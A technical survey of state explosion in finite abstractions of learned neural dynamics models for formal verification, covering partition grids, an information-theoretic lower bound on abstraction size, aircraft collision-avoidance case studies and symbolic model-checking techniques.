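# State explosion and how far abstraction of neural dynamics models has scaled

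## What a finite abstraction of a learned dynamics model is, and why its states multiply

A dynamics model, or world model, is a function that predicts the next state of an environment, or the next observation of it, from the current state and an action. Engineers have long derived these functions from physics, but increasingly they train a neural network on recorded data instead. They then use the network to plan a robot's moves or as a simulator for training a game-playing agent. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI would also base safety proofs on models of this kind.

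Proving anything about a trained network over all its inputs is hard because the inputs form a continuum and the network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of weights. A standard approach is to replace the network with a finite abstraction, a model with finitely many states that a computer can search exhaustively. If the abstraction includes everything the original can do, a safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original. But the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem computer scientists call state explosion.

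### The vocabulary, on a water tank

Suppose a tank four metres deep loses half its water every minute and a pump adds 1.2 metres, so a level of x metres becomes f(x) = 0.5x + 1.2. This formula is a dynamics model with one state variable, the water level. A network trained on logged water levels would also predict the next level, but nobody could read the rule off its weights. Leaving the pump off for a minute is a second action with its own formula, 0.5x. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) uses the same arrangement at a larger scale, with one trained network per action and random noise at every step.

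A transition system is a set of states and a list of which states can follow each one. *Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) draws it as a graph with states as nodes and moves as arrows. The graph of a traffic light has one node per colour. The tank is also a transition system, with infinitely many states and one arrow out of each.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and chance. If the pump jams one minute in twenty, the action "pump on" fills an empty tank to 1.2 metres with probability 0.95 and leaves it empty with probability 0.05.

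A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the level never reaches 3 metres. A reach-avoid property also requires the system to reach a goal. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, define it as the system being in the goal region at some step, having stayed inside the permitted domain and outside the unsafe regions at every earlier step. For the tank, the goal could be a level of 2 metres or more, with everything from 3 metres up unsafe. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, notes that such a property has a safety part and a liveness part (something good must eventually happen). Coarse abstractions interfere with verifying these two parts in different ways.

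Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive search of a finite model for a violation of the property. Given the traffic light and the rule "red never directly follows green", a model checker inspects every arrow; if one breaks the rule, it prints the offending run as a counterexample. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France founded the field independently in 1981, as their Turing Lecture *Model Checking* recounts. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) describes the method as applying to systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions. Neural networks need such an abstraction before they can be model checked.

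### From a grid to a proof

*An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) builds the finite model from a partition, which divides the state space into non-overlapping cells that cover it completely. Each cell becomes one abstract state. Cell Y gets a transition to cell Y' whenever some state in Y can move to some state in Y'. The abstraction is sound only if it includes all of these transitions, though it can also include others.

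Cut the tank into four cells of one metre each and keep the pump running:

| Cell | Levels now | Levels a minute later | Transitions to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 m | 1.2 to 1.7 m | B |
| B | 1 to 2 m | 1.7 to 2.2 m | B, C |
| C | 2 to 3 m | 2.2 to 2.7 m | C |
| D | 3 to 4 m | 2.7 to 3.2 m | C, D |

Suppose the level starts somewhere below 1 metre and must never reach 3 metres. The model checker starts at cell A, reaches B and then C, and finds no more cells. It never reaches cell D, so the abstraction is safe.

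A search over four cells is enough to cover infinitely many water levels because every real sequence of levels corresponds to a path in the graph. Whenever the water moves from one level to the next, the graph has a transition between the cells that hold those levels. The checker has already covered every path from A and found none that reaches D, so no real sequence starting in A reaches D either. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer state the general property that every trajectory of the system lies inside some trajectory of the abstraction. An abstraction with this property is called sound.

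With only two cells, low (0 to 2 metres) and high (2 to 4 metres), the abstraction produces a false alarm. Levels in the low cell move to between 1.2 and 2.2 metres, so low has a transition to high. The 3-metre line runs through the middle of the high cell, so the engineer must count the whole cell as unsafe to keep the abstraction sound. The checker therefore reports a violation, even though the level in any real run that starts below 2 metres rises towards 2.4 metres and never passes it. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer consider the extreme case of a single cell, which is sound but proves nothing because it includes every conceivable trajectory.

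Even the four-cell version raises a false alarm when the property requires the tank to eventually reach a certain level. An empty tank passes 2 metres in three minutes (1.2, 1.8, 2.1). But any level between 1 and 1.6 metres stays in B for at least one more minute, so the graph has a loop from B to itself, and therefore a path that enters B and never leaves.

Reed and colleagues ran into such loops in a three-variable system that spirals in towards a goal at the origin. When the equations were known, they could use a grid to prove that the system reaches the goal from anywhere in the space. When the dynamics were estimated from data, the estimation error added loops in the slow-moving directions and the proof failed, although the real system still reached the goal. Their method sorts cells into those guaranteed to satisfy the property, those certain to violate it, and those where the answer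 is unknown. False alarms fall into the unknown group. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, make a corresponding distinction between sound abstractions, where failure to find a proof or a controller is inconclusive, and complete ones, where the search succeeds on the abstraction exactly when it would succeed on the original.

If the pump can randomly jam, the probability of moving from B to C is 0.95 for levels of 1.6 metres and above and zero below that, so no single number is right for the whole cell. An interval MDP stores the range of probabilities, here 0 to 0.95, and the checker computes the best and worst cases those ranges allow. Adams and colleagues build interval MDPs from neural dynamics models with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

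A sound abstraction of a learned model supports proofs about that model. Whether those proofs also hold for the physical tank depends on how closely the network matches it, unless the abstraction also accounts for a bound on the learning error, as in the work of Reed and colleagues.

### Counting the cells

When the answer is "unknown", the usual remedy is a finer partition. A uniform grid with k cells for each of n variables has kⁿ cells. Ten cells per variable is a modest choice (40 centimetres each in the tank), and it gives the following.

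| Variables (n) | Cells (10ⁿ) | Ordered pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 12 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 26 | 10²⁶ | 10⁵² |

A machine that handled a billion cells a second would need 17 minutes for twelve variables and about three billion years for 26. The last column matters because random noise can carry a state from any cell to any other, so Adams and colleagues need probability bounds for every pair. They replace the optimisation problem behind each pair with a few function evaluations, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of cells. Refining the abstraction by halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for six variables and 67 million for 26.

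The growth in states becomes a problem even with few variables. Reed and colleagues tried a coarse grid on a six-variable version of their spiralling system. After 51 minutes, the only states they had proved would reach the goal were those already in it.

States multiply the same way in software. Katoen's example is a program with 10 locations, three true-or-false variables and five integers between 0 and 9. It has 10 × 2³ × 10⁵, or 8 million, states (the lecture slide lists 800,000, which is too low by a factor of ten). Adding one array of 50 bits multiplies the number of states by 2⁵⁰, to roughly 10²².

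### Counting the states of a world model that sees images

Models that learn from camera images, rather than from a few physical variables, compress each image into an internal vector, the latent state, and predict the next latent state from it. In some of these models, part of the vector is already discrete, so its possible values can be counted without drawing a grid. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced DreamerV2, an Atari-playing agent that uses 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. That allows 32³² = 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The agent learned from 468 billion imagined states, so training can have covered at most one combination in 3 × 10³⁶.

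The number of possible states varies across the Dreamer family, and 10⁴⁸ is the figure for DreamerV2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) gives its successor, DreamerV3, 32 categorical variables at every model size but varies the values per variable from 16 to 96, with 64 in the default model. The count is therefore 3 × 10³⁸ for the smallest model, 6 × 10⁵⁷ for the default and 3 × 10⁶³ for the largest. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the small version as 32 by 32, the same as DreamerV2. *DreamFormer* (2026), a robot-manipulation model that takes in several high-resolution camera views, uses 64 variables with 32 values each, which gives 2 × 10⁹⁶ states.

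All these figures count only the categorical part of the state. Dreamer models also carry a recurrent memory, a vector of real numbers that summarises the past. In the DreamerV3 implementation that *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examines, the memory has 512 entries and the categorical part has 1,024 (the 32 variables written out as ones and zeros, with exactly 32 ones). Dividing the range of each memory entry into just two cells would multiply the 10⁴⁸ categorical states by 2⁵¹², giving about 10²⁰² states.

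These are counts of possible states, and a basic model checker enumerates only the reachable ones. In DreamerV3, however, every combination of values is reachable. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical prediction to stop the predictions from becoming deterministic, so every value of every variable keeps a positive probability at every step. Any combination can therefore follow any other, though the probability can be as low as about 10⁻¹¹² in the 32-by-32 case. If even one combination counts as unsafe, the claim that the model never reaches an unsafe state is false, and it only makes sense to ask how probable a failure is.

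*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the newer Dreamer 4, which compresses video into continuous representations. The model has no finite number of states until someone chooses a partition.

### Four achievements that pass for one another

Papers on neural dynamics use similar terms, such as "abstract", "verify" or "scale to" a given number of dimensions, to report four different accomplishments.

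The method that takes the least computation is to extract a finite model by running the network many times and recording which cell follows which. In the tank example, suppose we sample cell B at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 metres. The next levels are 1.75, 1.85 and 1.95 metres, all in B, so the extracted model wrongly omits the transition from B to C, which occurs from other levels in B.

Proving the finite model sound requires showing that it includes every transition from every point in every cell. Adams and colleagues enclose the network's output over each cell between two linear functions, because the exact set of outputs is intractable to compute. Reed and colleagues use statistical bounds on the regression error and on the encoding of regions, and obtain a guarantee with at least 99.99% confidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for addressing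 soundness during training, with agents building a symbolic abstraction alongside the predictive model. It points to methods that learn world models with a measurable abstraction error. Extraction doesn't provide such a measurement, but a measured error can be used to prove soundness only if it bounds the worst case and the checker takes it into account.

A model checker, such as PRISM or Storm for probabilistic models, checks whether the finite model satisfies a property. Its result applies only to that model. For the model extracted from three samples, a checker would correctly report that a tank starting below 1 metre never reaches 2 metres, but the real tank reaches that level in three minutes.

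A reachability tool can enclose a reachable set without building a finite model. It takes one initial region, say levels between 0.5 and 0.6 metres, and computes where the dynamics take the whole interval, which is 1.45 to 1.5 after one minute, 1.925 to 1.95 after two, and 2.1625 to 2.175 after three. If the enclosures stay clear of the unsafe region, every start in that interval is safe for those three minutes. Because the tool follows a single set, the computation need not grow like kⁿ, which is why results in many dimensions are often of this kind. However, each result covers only its initial region. In twelve dimensions, a box one tenth as wide as the space in each direction fills one part in 10¹² of it, so covering the whole space with such boxes would again require a grid of 10¹² cells.

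### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether this growth rules out proofs about large world models. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat it as a basic limit and derive a lower bound on the size of any abstraction of a given accuracy. Others hold that it can be avoided by exploiting a system's structure, as it was for many hardware and software designs with too many states for a computer to list. Samari and colleagues count compositional methods, which treat a system part by part, among the three pillars of the field. A third group thinks the count is overstated because real dynamics occupy few dimensions. The 26 variables in the largest example of Reed and colleagues are two position coordinates and 24 range readings that depend on them, and an abstraction in two latent dimensions was enough to verify almost half of the latent space. Advocates of sampling consider the count irrelevant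 because the number of random runs needed to estimate a failure probability depends on the precision and confidence wanted, not on the number of states. However, the result is an estimate with a stated chance of error and proves nothing about individual runs.

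## The view that exponential growth is a basic limit

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer prove that no partition of the state space avoids exponential growth if the abstraction must track the system's trajectories to a given average accuracy. This is more general than counting the cells of a uniform grid, because it also covers partitions whose cells are larger where little happens, follow the system's flow, or aren't boxes. Their proof uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that determines how far one can compress a message when some loss of quality is acceptable.

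### Abstraction as lossy compression

A JPEG encoder compresses a photograph into a short file, and a viewer decodes the file into a picture close to the original. The rate is the logarithm of the number of different files the encoder can produce. The distortion is the average difference between the decoded picture and the original.

An abstraction does the same to trajectories. In the water tank example with four one-metre cells, a tank that starts at 0.5 metres has successive readings of 0.5, 1.45 and 1.925 metres. The encoder keeps only the starting cell, A. The decoder then returns every trajectory the graph allows from A, with the first level in A, the second in B and the third in B or C. Because the abstraction is sound, the true trajectory is among them, but so are trajectories that end just under 3 metres.

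Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer compare the true trajectory with the allowed trajectory farthest from it, because a safety proof must cover the worst case. Here the largest gaps at the three readings are 0.5, 0.55 and 1.075 metres. The mean of their squares is 0.57, so the typical error is about 0.75 metres. The distortion D of the abstraction is the squared error averaged over all starting levels. The rate is the logarithm of N, the number of cells, and here N is 4.

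### The lower bound

For a system with n state variables, every abstraction with N cells satisfies

D ≥ K · N^(−2/n)

where

K = (1/l) · c^(−2/n) · [ (n/2) · e^(2h/n − 1) · Γ(1 + n/2)^(−2/n) + e^(2h∞/n) ].

The symbols in K describe the system and not the partition:

- l is the number of readings in a trajectory.
- h is the entropy of the trajectories, which is larger the more widely the dynamics spread them out. h∞ is a stricter entropy that depends only on where the trajectories lie most densely.
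- c is the smallest constant for which a ball of any radius r contains at most c·rⁿ of the set of trajectories, measured as an n-dimensional volume.
- Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. For even n, Γ(1 + n/2) is (n/2)!.

The theorem also has a free parameter that can tighten the bound. The formula above sets this parameter to infinity, which makes the bound easy to invert.

The two terms in the square brackets come from a geometric argument. Each cell has a smallest ball containing everything the decoder returns for it. The squared distance from the true trajectory to the farthest returned one is at least the squared distance from the true trajectory to the ball's centre, plus the squared radius. Replacing trajectories by N centres is ordinary compression, so a classical limit due to Claude Shannon applies to the first term. The second term is bounded because the N balls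 must together cover all the trajectories and each covers at most c·rⁿ of them, so the balls cannot all be small. The argument holds for cells of any shape, even if they overlap.

Solving for N gives the minimum number of cells:

N ≥ (K/D)^(n/2).

D is a squared distance, so it equals ε², where ε is the typical error. The minimum is then (√K/ε)ⁿ, and halving ε multiplies it by 2ⁿ. The exponent is really the dimension of the set of trajectories. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer assume that the states fill all n dimensions, which researchers who expect learned dynamics to have few effective dimensions would dispute.

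The formula is easiest to apply to a system that never moves. The paper includes this example because abstracting such a system amounts to recording its starting point. The table applies the bound to starting points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, with a typical error of 0.1 or 0.05 in each coordinate. A uniform grid with eight cells per variable reaches the error of 0.1.

| Variables (n) | Minimum cells, error 0.1 | Minimum cells, error 0.05 | Cost of halving the error | Uniform grid, error 0.1 |
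|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 87 | × 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 3,700 | 240,000 | × 64 | 262,000 |
| 12 | 6.9 million | 28 billion | × 4,096 | 69 billion |

The grid uses about 3 times the minimum number of cells in two dimensions, 70 times in six and 10,000 times in twelve. The theorem therefore allows partitions with far fewer, better-shaped cells, but it doesn't show that any partition reaches the minimum, and even the minimum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

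### How close the bound comes to real abstractions

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer could compute the true optimum in one case, the doubling map. This map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Its best abstraction is a uniform grid, and the bound on D is consistently half the distortion of that grid. With a single variable, halving D multiplies the number of cells by only √2, so the bound is nearly tight.

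The doubling map is also chaotic, with small differences between starting points doubling at every step. The formula for the optimum implies that keeping the typical error at 0.1 takes about 20 cells for trajectories of three readings, 64 for five and 1,400 for ten. A system with one variable can therefore need many cells if its dynamics are complex enough. The entropy h represents this effect in the general bound.

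They also built uniform grids for a nonlinear three-variable system, from 10 × 10 × 10 to 100 × 100 × 100 cells. The measured distortion was generally about 100 times the bound. If some partition met the bound, it would need only a thousandth as many cells. They take the gap as a sign of how wasteful uniform grids may be, but they did not compute the optimum for this system, so part of the gap may come from a loose bound.

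For systems that settle quickly to an equilibrium, the number of cells needed need not grow with dimension. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer divide the space around the equilibrium into nested shells so that every trajectory moves inward by at least one shell per step. If the function that defines the shells halves at each step and the outermost shell has radius 1, then 17 cells bring the long-run typical error below 0.01, whether the system has two variables or two hundred. The abstraction is very inaccurate during the first steps, but those steps hardly affect the average over a long enough trajectory. A simplified version of the theorem shows that, for any fixed trajectory length, the minimum number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

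### What the theorem does not cover

The bound concerns average error, but the same minimum applies to worst-case error, because an abstraction that keeps every trajectory within some error also keeps the average within it. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat only deterministic systems without inputs and leave control inputs to future work. The neural dynamics models of Adams and colleagues have both actions and noise, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

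A larger gap is that the theorem requires accuracy everywhere, while a safety proof needs only one property. If we divide the tank's levels into two cells at 2.4 metres, where the level settles, instead of at 2 metres, any level in the lower cell moves to between 1.2 and 2.4 metres, so it stays in that cell. The abstraction therefore proves that a tank starting below 2.4 metres never reaches 3 metres, although it predicts the level only to within about a metre at best. The same method works in any number of dimensions. For 26 separate tanks, two cells are enough to prove them all safe, one containing the states where every level is at or below 2.4 metres and the other containing the rest.

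Samari and colleagues describe barrier certificates, functions that separate the starting states from the unsafe ones and typically must not increase along any trajectory. Such a function proves the system safe without a grid, but finding one is the hard part. A failed search generally doesn't show whether the system is safe.

### How large the grids have become

Some of the largest grids built around neural networks are for aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of approaching aircraft, looks up its advice in tables too large for some avionics hardware, so engineers have proposed replacing the tables with smaller neural networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open imitations of ACAS X: VerticalCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS,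 which tells them to turn. They tried to prove that two aircraft could never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The method runs a network verifier on each cell to find all the advice the network could issue there. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could occupy one second later. The computation stops when it reaches a collision cell or when the set of reachable cells no longer changes. VerticalCAS required 653,600 cells, 52.5 million verifier queries and 5.5 hours of processor time. HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours.

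Both proofs succeeded only within narrow limits. The VerticalCAS proof assumed an intruder in level flight and tolerated deviations of up to 5 feet per second squared in the pilot's acceleration, but failed at 6. For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds of both aircraft and proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but the proof failed when they allowed slightly different turn rates. Adding position errors of up to 5% made the queries take about 100 times as long, and the proof failed. Letting both speeds vary, with only ten slices for each, would have required 7.4 billion cells and nearly 23,000 hours if each query took as long as before.

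Adams and colleagues built much smaller abstractions, with at most five variables, for neural networks that model the dynamics themselves. They used a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, abstract unknown systems from recorded transitions, without training a network. Their largest case is a simulated robot moving on a plane, with two position and two velocity variables. They say systems of this size were previously intractable for data-driven abstraction.

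| System | Variables | Cells | Cells per variable in an equal-sized uniform grid | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural dynamics model | 2 | 1,500 | 39 | 65 seconds |
| Neural model of a car | 3 | 10,000 | 22 | 36 minutes |
| Neural dynamics model | 5 | 15,000 | 7 | 2 hours |
| VerticalCAS | 3 | 653,600 | 87 | 5.5 processor-hours |
| HorizontalCAS | 3 | 74.1 million | 420 | 227 processor-hours |
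| Planar robot, from data | 4 | 810,000 | 30 | 2.3 hours |

The times are not strictly comparable because the aircraft times cover only the network queries, while the robot time covers only building the abstraction. Among the neural dynamics models, resolution falls steeply as variables are added. If the 74.1 million cells of HorizontalCAS were spread evenly over 12 variables, each variable would have between four and five intervals, and over 26 variables each would have two.

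With n variables and k cells per variable, an ordinary interval MDP stores 2k²ⁿ probability bounds per action. Nazeri and colleagues assume that the noise affects each variable independently, so they can store the bounds for each variable separately, which takes only 2nkⁿ⁺¹ numbers per action. For the robot, this cut memory use from 80 GB to 3.4 GB, so the abstraction fit on a laptop with 18 GB.

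But the number of states is still kⁿ, and the amount of data needed grows with it. To certify that the robot reaches its goal with a probability of at least 87%, Nazeri and colleagues used 25,000 samples for each combination of 810,000 cells and nine actions, or 182 billion in all. With 1,000 samples per combination, the certified probability fell to 50%.

### Faster hardware

Software for building finite abstractions includes SCOTS (Rungger and Zamani, 2016) and several later tools that spread the work over many processors. *AMYTISS* (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) presents one that runs on pFaces, a framework for parallel computing on processors and graphics cards. The paper uses it to design a parking controller for a seven-variable model of a BMW 320i. On a benchmark with 12 variables, the tool took 30 seconds, about 375 times faster than an earlier tool, StocHy, which took more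 than three hours.

That benchmark has only two cells per variable, or 4,096 states. AMYTISS's introductory example, a robot with two variables, has about 50 times as many state-input pairs. Lavaei and colleagues advise readers to look at a system's size rather than its dimension.

*IMPaCT* (2024), a newer parallel tool for interval MDPs, gives an explicit formula for its computational complexity, in which the work grows exponentially with the number of variables and is divided by the number of threads. At ten cells per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of pairs of cells by 100, so a 375-fold speed-up offsets the added work of little more than one extra variable.

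### What adaptive partitions save

Adaptive partitions start coarse and split cells only where the proof requires smaller ones. Adams and colleagues score each cell by combining the gap between the best-case and worst-case probabilities of success from that cell with the uncertainty in the model's probability of entering it. They split the highest-scoring cells along a single variable each, which makes two cells instead of the 2ⁿ produced by splitting along all n variables.

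In the car example, the car had to overtake an obstacle and reach a goal. The fine cells were concentrated in critical places such as the corners of the obstacle, and the final abstraction had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid at its finest resolution. A fivefold saving allows cells about 1.7 times narrower in each direction in three dimensions, but only 1.14 times narrower in 12 dimensions.

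Julian and Kochenderfer also used smaller cells where the aircraft are close together, but did not measure the saving against a uniform grid. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer point out that earlier work on adaptive and multi-resolution partitions does not quantify the trade-off between size and accuracy. Their theorem covers such partitions. It implies that, for average accuracy across the whole space, adapting the cells can bring an abstraction closer to the minimum size but cannot lower the exponent.

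For a single property, an adaptive partition can do somewhat better. One way to focus the effort is to work backwards from the states to avoid. Bak and Tran (2022) did this with rounded states in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, and found the compressed system unsafe even with perfect sensors, its advice followed instantly and an intruder flying straight. Proving a system safe, by contrast, means separating all the states that can lead to a collision from those that cannot.

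Suppose only the cells along the boundary between those two groups need full resolution. A boundary in n-dimensional space generally has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of fine cells grows roughly as kⁿ⁻¹ instead of kⁿ. With k = 100 cells per variable, this reduces the count from a million to roughly ten thousand for three variables, and from 10²⁴ to about 10²² for 12 variables, which is still far too many to build.

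## The view that techniques from hardware and software verification can be carried over

In the 1980s, hardware engineers faced the same exponential growth in states, and within about ten years they were verifying circuits with far more states than any computer could list. This is the main precedent for expecting that neural dynamics models can be handled too.

McMillan (1992) recounts in *Symbolic Model Checking* that the first model checkers built the complete state graph before searching it, and found bugs in small but subtle circuits. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, put the limit of such methods at about 10⁸ reachable states. They went beyond 10²⁰ by storing sets of states as formulas instead of lists. One of their examples, a processor pipeline with four 12-bit registers, has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998), in *Compositional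 Reasoning in Model Checking*, gave 10¹²⁰ states as the largest size, and listed parts of the PCI bus and an aircraft controller among the industrial systems verified. McMillan's checker also found errors in a commercial multiprocessor's cache protocol that random simulation would have been very unlikely to trigger.

The categorical part of DreamerV2's latent state has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, and DreamFormer's has about 2 × 10⁹⁶, so the number of states alone doesn't rule out using hardware verification techniques on such models. Each technique exploits a particular regularity in the system, which a learned transition function may or may not have.

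### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart for a yes-or-no function of several bits. It tests the bits in a fixed order, and any branches that would continue identically are merged. Suppose an alarm sounds if bits a and b are both 1, or if c and d are both 1:

| Node | Bit tested | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | node 3 | node 2 |
| 2 | b | node 3 | "yes" |
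| 3 | c | "no" | node 4 |
| 4 | d | "no" | "yes" |

This diagram has four tests and two answers, while a full decision tree would need 15 tests. The diagram needs fewer because three of the four combinations of a and b share the tests from node 3 onward. Once the first pair has failed, it no longer matters which of its bits was 0.

The size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) extends this example to n pairs. The diagram has 2n + 2 nodes if the two bits of each pair are adjacent, but 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the first bits of all the pairs come before any of the second bits. For 32 pairs, that is 66 nodes versus 8.6 billion. Bryant explains the difference by imagining a processor that reads the bits one at a time. If the processor has to store b bits at some point to finish the calculation, the diagram needs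 at least 2ᵇ nodes after that point.

A symbolic model checker writes each state as a string of bits and stores a set of states as a decision diagram that evaluates to true for exactly the states in the set. The size of the diagram depends little on the size of the set. For example, the diagram for the set of all states is a single node labelled "true", however many states there are. A second diagram, over two copies of the bits, records which states can follow which. The checker combines the two diagrams to compute all the successors of a set at once, and repeats this until the set of reachable states stops growing.

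In the pipelines that Burch and colleagues verified, the transition diagram grew only linearly with register width. They grouped the bits by position, so that only the control bits and the carry from addition had to pass from one group to the next. Bryant checked the gate-level design of a 64-bit arithmetic unit against its specification. The unit has 134 input bits and therefore 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ input combinations, but the largest diagram had only 2,897 nodes. DreamerV2's categorical variables take up 160 bits, not many more than the unit's 134 input bits.

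### Multiplication and weighted sums

Neural networks consist mostly of arithmetic, and some arithmetic is hard for decision diagrams. Burch and colleagues warned that adding a multiply instruction to their pipeline would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. Bryant proved that, whatever the order of the input bits, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram of at least 2^(n/8) nodes.

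The proof uses the fact that multiplying a number by a power of two shifts its bits to the left. If the diagram tests bits of the number before the bits that determine the shift, it must keep track of every bit that might land in the output position. Bryant shows by counting pairs of bits that, for every order of testing the bits, some output position has at least n/8 such bits. The bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but real diagrams are much larger. For numbers longer than 10 bits, some outputs needed more than 100,000 nodes.

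This theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary layers of a trained network, where the weights are constants and only the inputs vary. It is more relevant to attention layers and gated recurrent units, which multiply two computed values.

For an ordinary neuron, the size of the diagram depends on the weights. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) studies functions that output 1 when a weighted sum of n bits reaches a threshold. If the weights grow no faster than a polynomial in n, so does the diagram. With exponentially large weights, some of these functions need at least 2^(√n/2) nodes, whatever the order of the variables. Even large weights allow a diagram of polynomial size if they are all powers of two, as Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove in *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2014).

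A neuron with 512 one-bit inputs and weights of +1 or −1, as in a binarized network, is easy to represent as a binary decision diagram. After i inputs the running total has at most i + 1 possible values, so the diagram has at most about 131,000 nodes. For k inputs of n bits each and integer weights up to W, *OBDD-Based Representation of Interval Graphs* (2013) cites a bound on the number of nodes proportional to k²Wn. With 512 eight-bit inputs and weights up to 127, that bound is about 270 million nodes multiplied by a constant.

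But a dynamics model has to predict the whole next state, which takes many neurons. If ten of the binarized neurons read the same 512 inputs, Bryant's processor must store ten running totals. Halfway through the inputs, there can be up to 257¹⁰ (about 10²⁴) combinations of these totals. Reordering the inputs can't separate the totals, because every neuron uses every input.

Hardware tools often avoid building this joint diagram by keeping a separate one for each component. Berezin and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-bit counter, in which each bit's next value depends only on its own current value and those of the lower bits. If the checker processes the top bit's diagram first, it can then drop that bit's current value from the calculation, because the other two diagrams don't use it. In the reverse order, it can't drop any current value until it has processed all three diagrams.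 The method relies on most components depending on only a few variables. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, so no order lets the checker drop an input before the end.

### Independent actions and interchangeable parts

Partial-order reduction cuts the number of states a search has to visit when actions commute, meaning that they lead to the same state in either order. Suppose two tanks each have a valve, and a controller opens the valves one at a time, with the same result in either order. A full search visits four states (both closed, only the first open, only the second open, both open), but a search that follows just one order visits three. Ten valves can be opened in about 3.6 million orders, and a full search visits 1,024 states, while a search that follows one order visits 11. The reduction is valid only if the property being checked doesn't depend on the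 states left out.

Burch and colleagues point out that this technique doesn't help with synchronous machines, whose parts all change in the same step. Most neural dynamics models are synchronous, since one pass through the network computes the entire next state. Their actions generally don't commute either. In the water tank of the earlier sections, running the pump for a minute and then switching it off for a minute takes a level x to 0.25x + 0.6, while the opposite order takes it to 0.25x + 1.2, which is 60 centimetres higher. Even when two actions commute in the real world, a trained network is likely to reproduce this only approximately, and the standard reduction requires them to commute exactly.

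Symmetry reduction applies to systems with interchangeable components. With four cells per tank, 26 identical tanks have 4²⁶, or 4.5 × 10¹⁵, joint states. If only the number of tanks in each cell matters, there are 3,654. This reduction requires both the transition rule and the property to treat all the tanks alike. A fully connected network trained on data from these tanks would have different weights for each tank, so swapping two tanks' levels in the input would generally change the predicted values as well as their order. A network that applies the same weights to every tank has the symmetry by construction.

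Perfect symmetry among n objects reduces the number of states by at most a factor of n!, which is 24 for four objects. A scene with one robot arm, one cup and one table has no interchangeable objects, so this kind of symmetry gives no reduction.

### Short counterexamples and compact invariants

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, replaced decision diagrams with SAT solvers, programs that search for variable values that make a logical formula true. This avoided the diagrams' excessive memory use. In bounded model checking, the formula describes a run of k steps that begins in a permitted starting state, follows the transition rule at every step and violates the property. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, no violation occurs within k steps.

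For example, suppose the claim is that the level in a tank never passes 2 metres if it starts below 1 metre. With k = 1 the solver finds no solution, because the level after one minute is at most 1.7 metres. With k = 2 it can return the levels 0.9, 1.65 and 2.025 metres.

The method works for any transition rule that can be written as a formula, provided the counterexample is short. SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and other theories, can take a neural network as the rule. The formula for k steps contains k copies of the network. In each copy, every neuron of the common ReLU type, which replaces negative values with zero, adds a choice between two cases. A network with five layers of 100 such neurons, within the range that Adams and colleagues abstracted, gives 5,000 choices over ten steps. Solvers can rule out many combinations at a time, but in the worst case the work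 grows exponentially with the number of choices.

Proving safety for all time requires an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state and has no transition leading out of it. Checking a proposed invariant involves only one step of the dynamics. The condition "every level is at or below 2.4 metres", which proved the 26 tanks safe with only two cells, is an invariant. So is the looser condition "every level is below 3 metres", because every level is then below 2.7 metres after one step.

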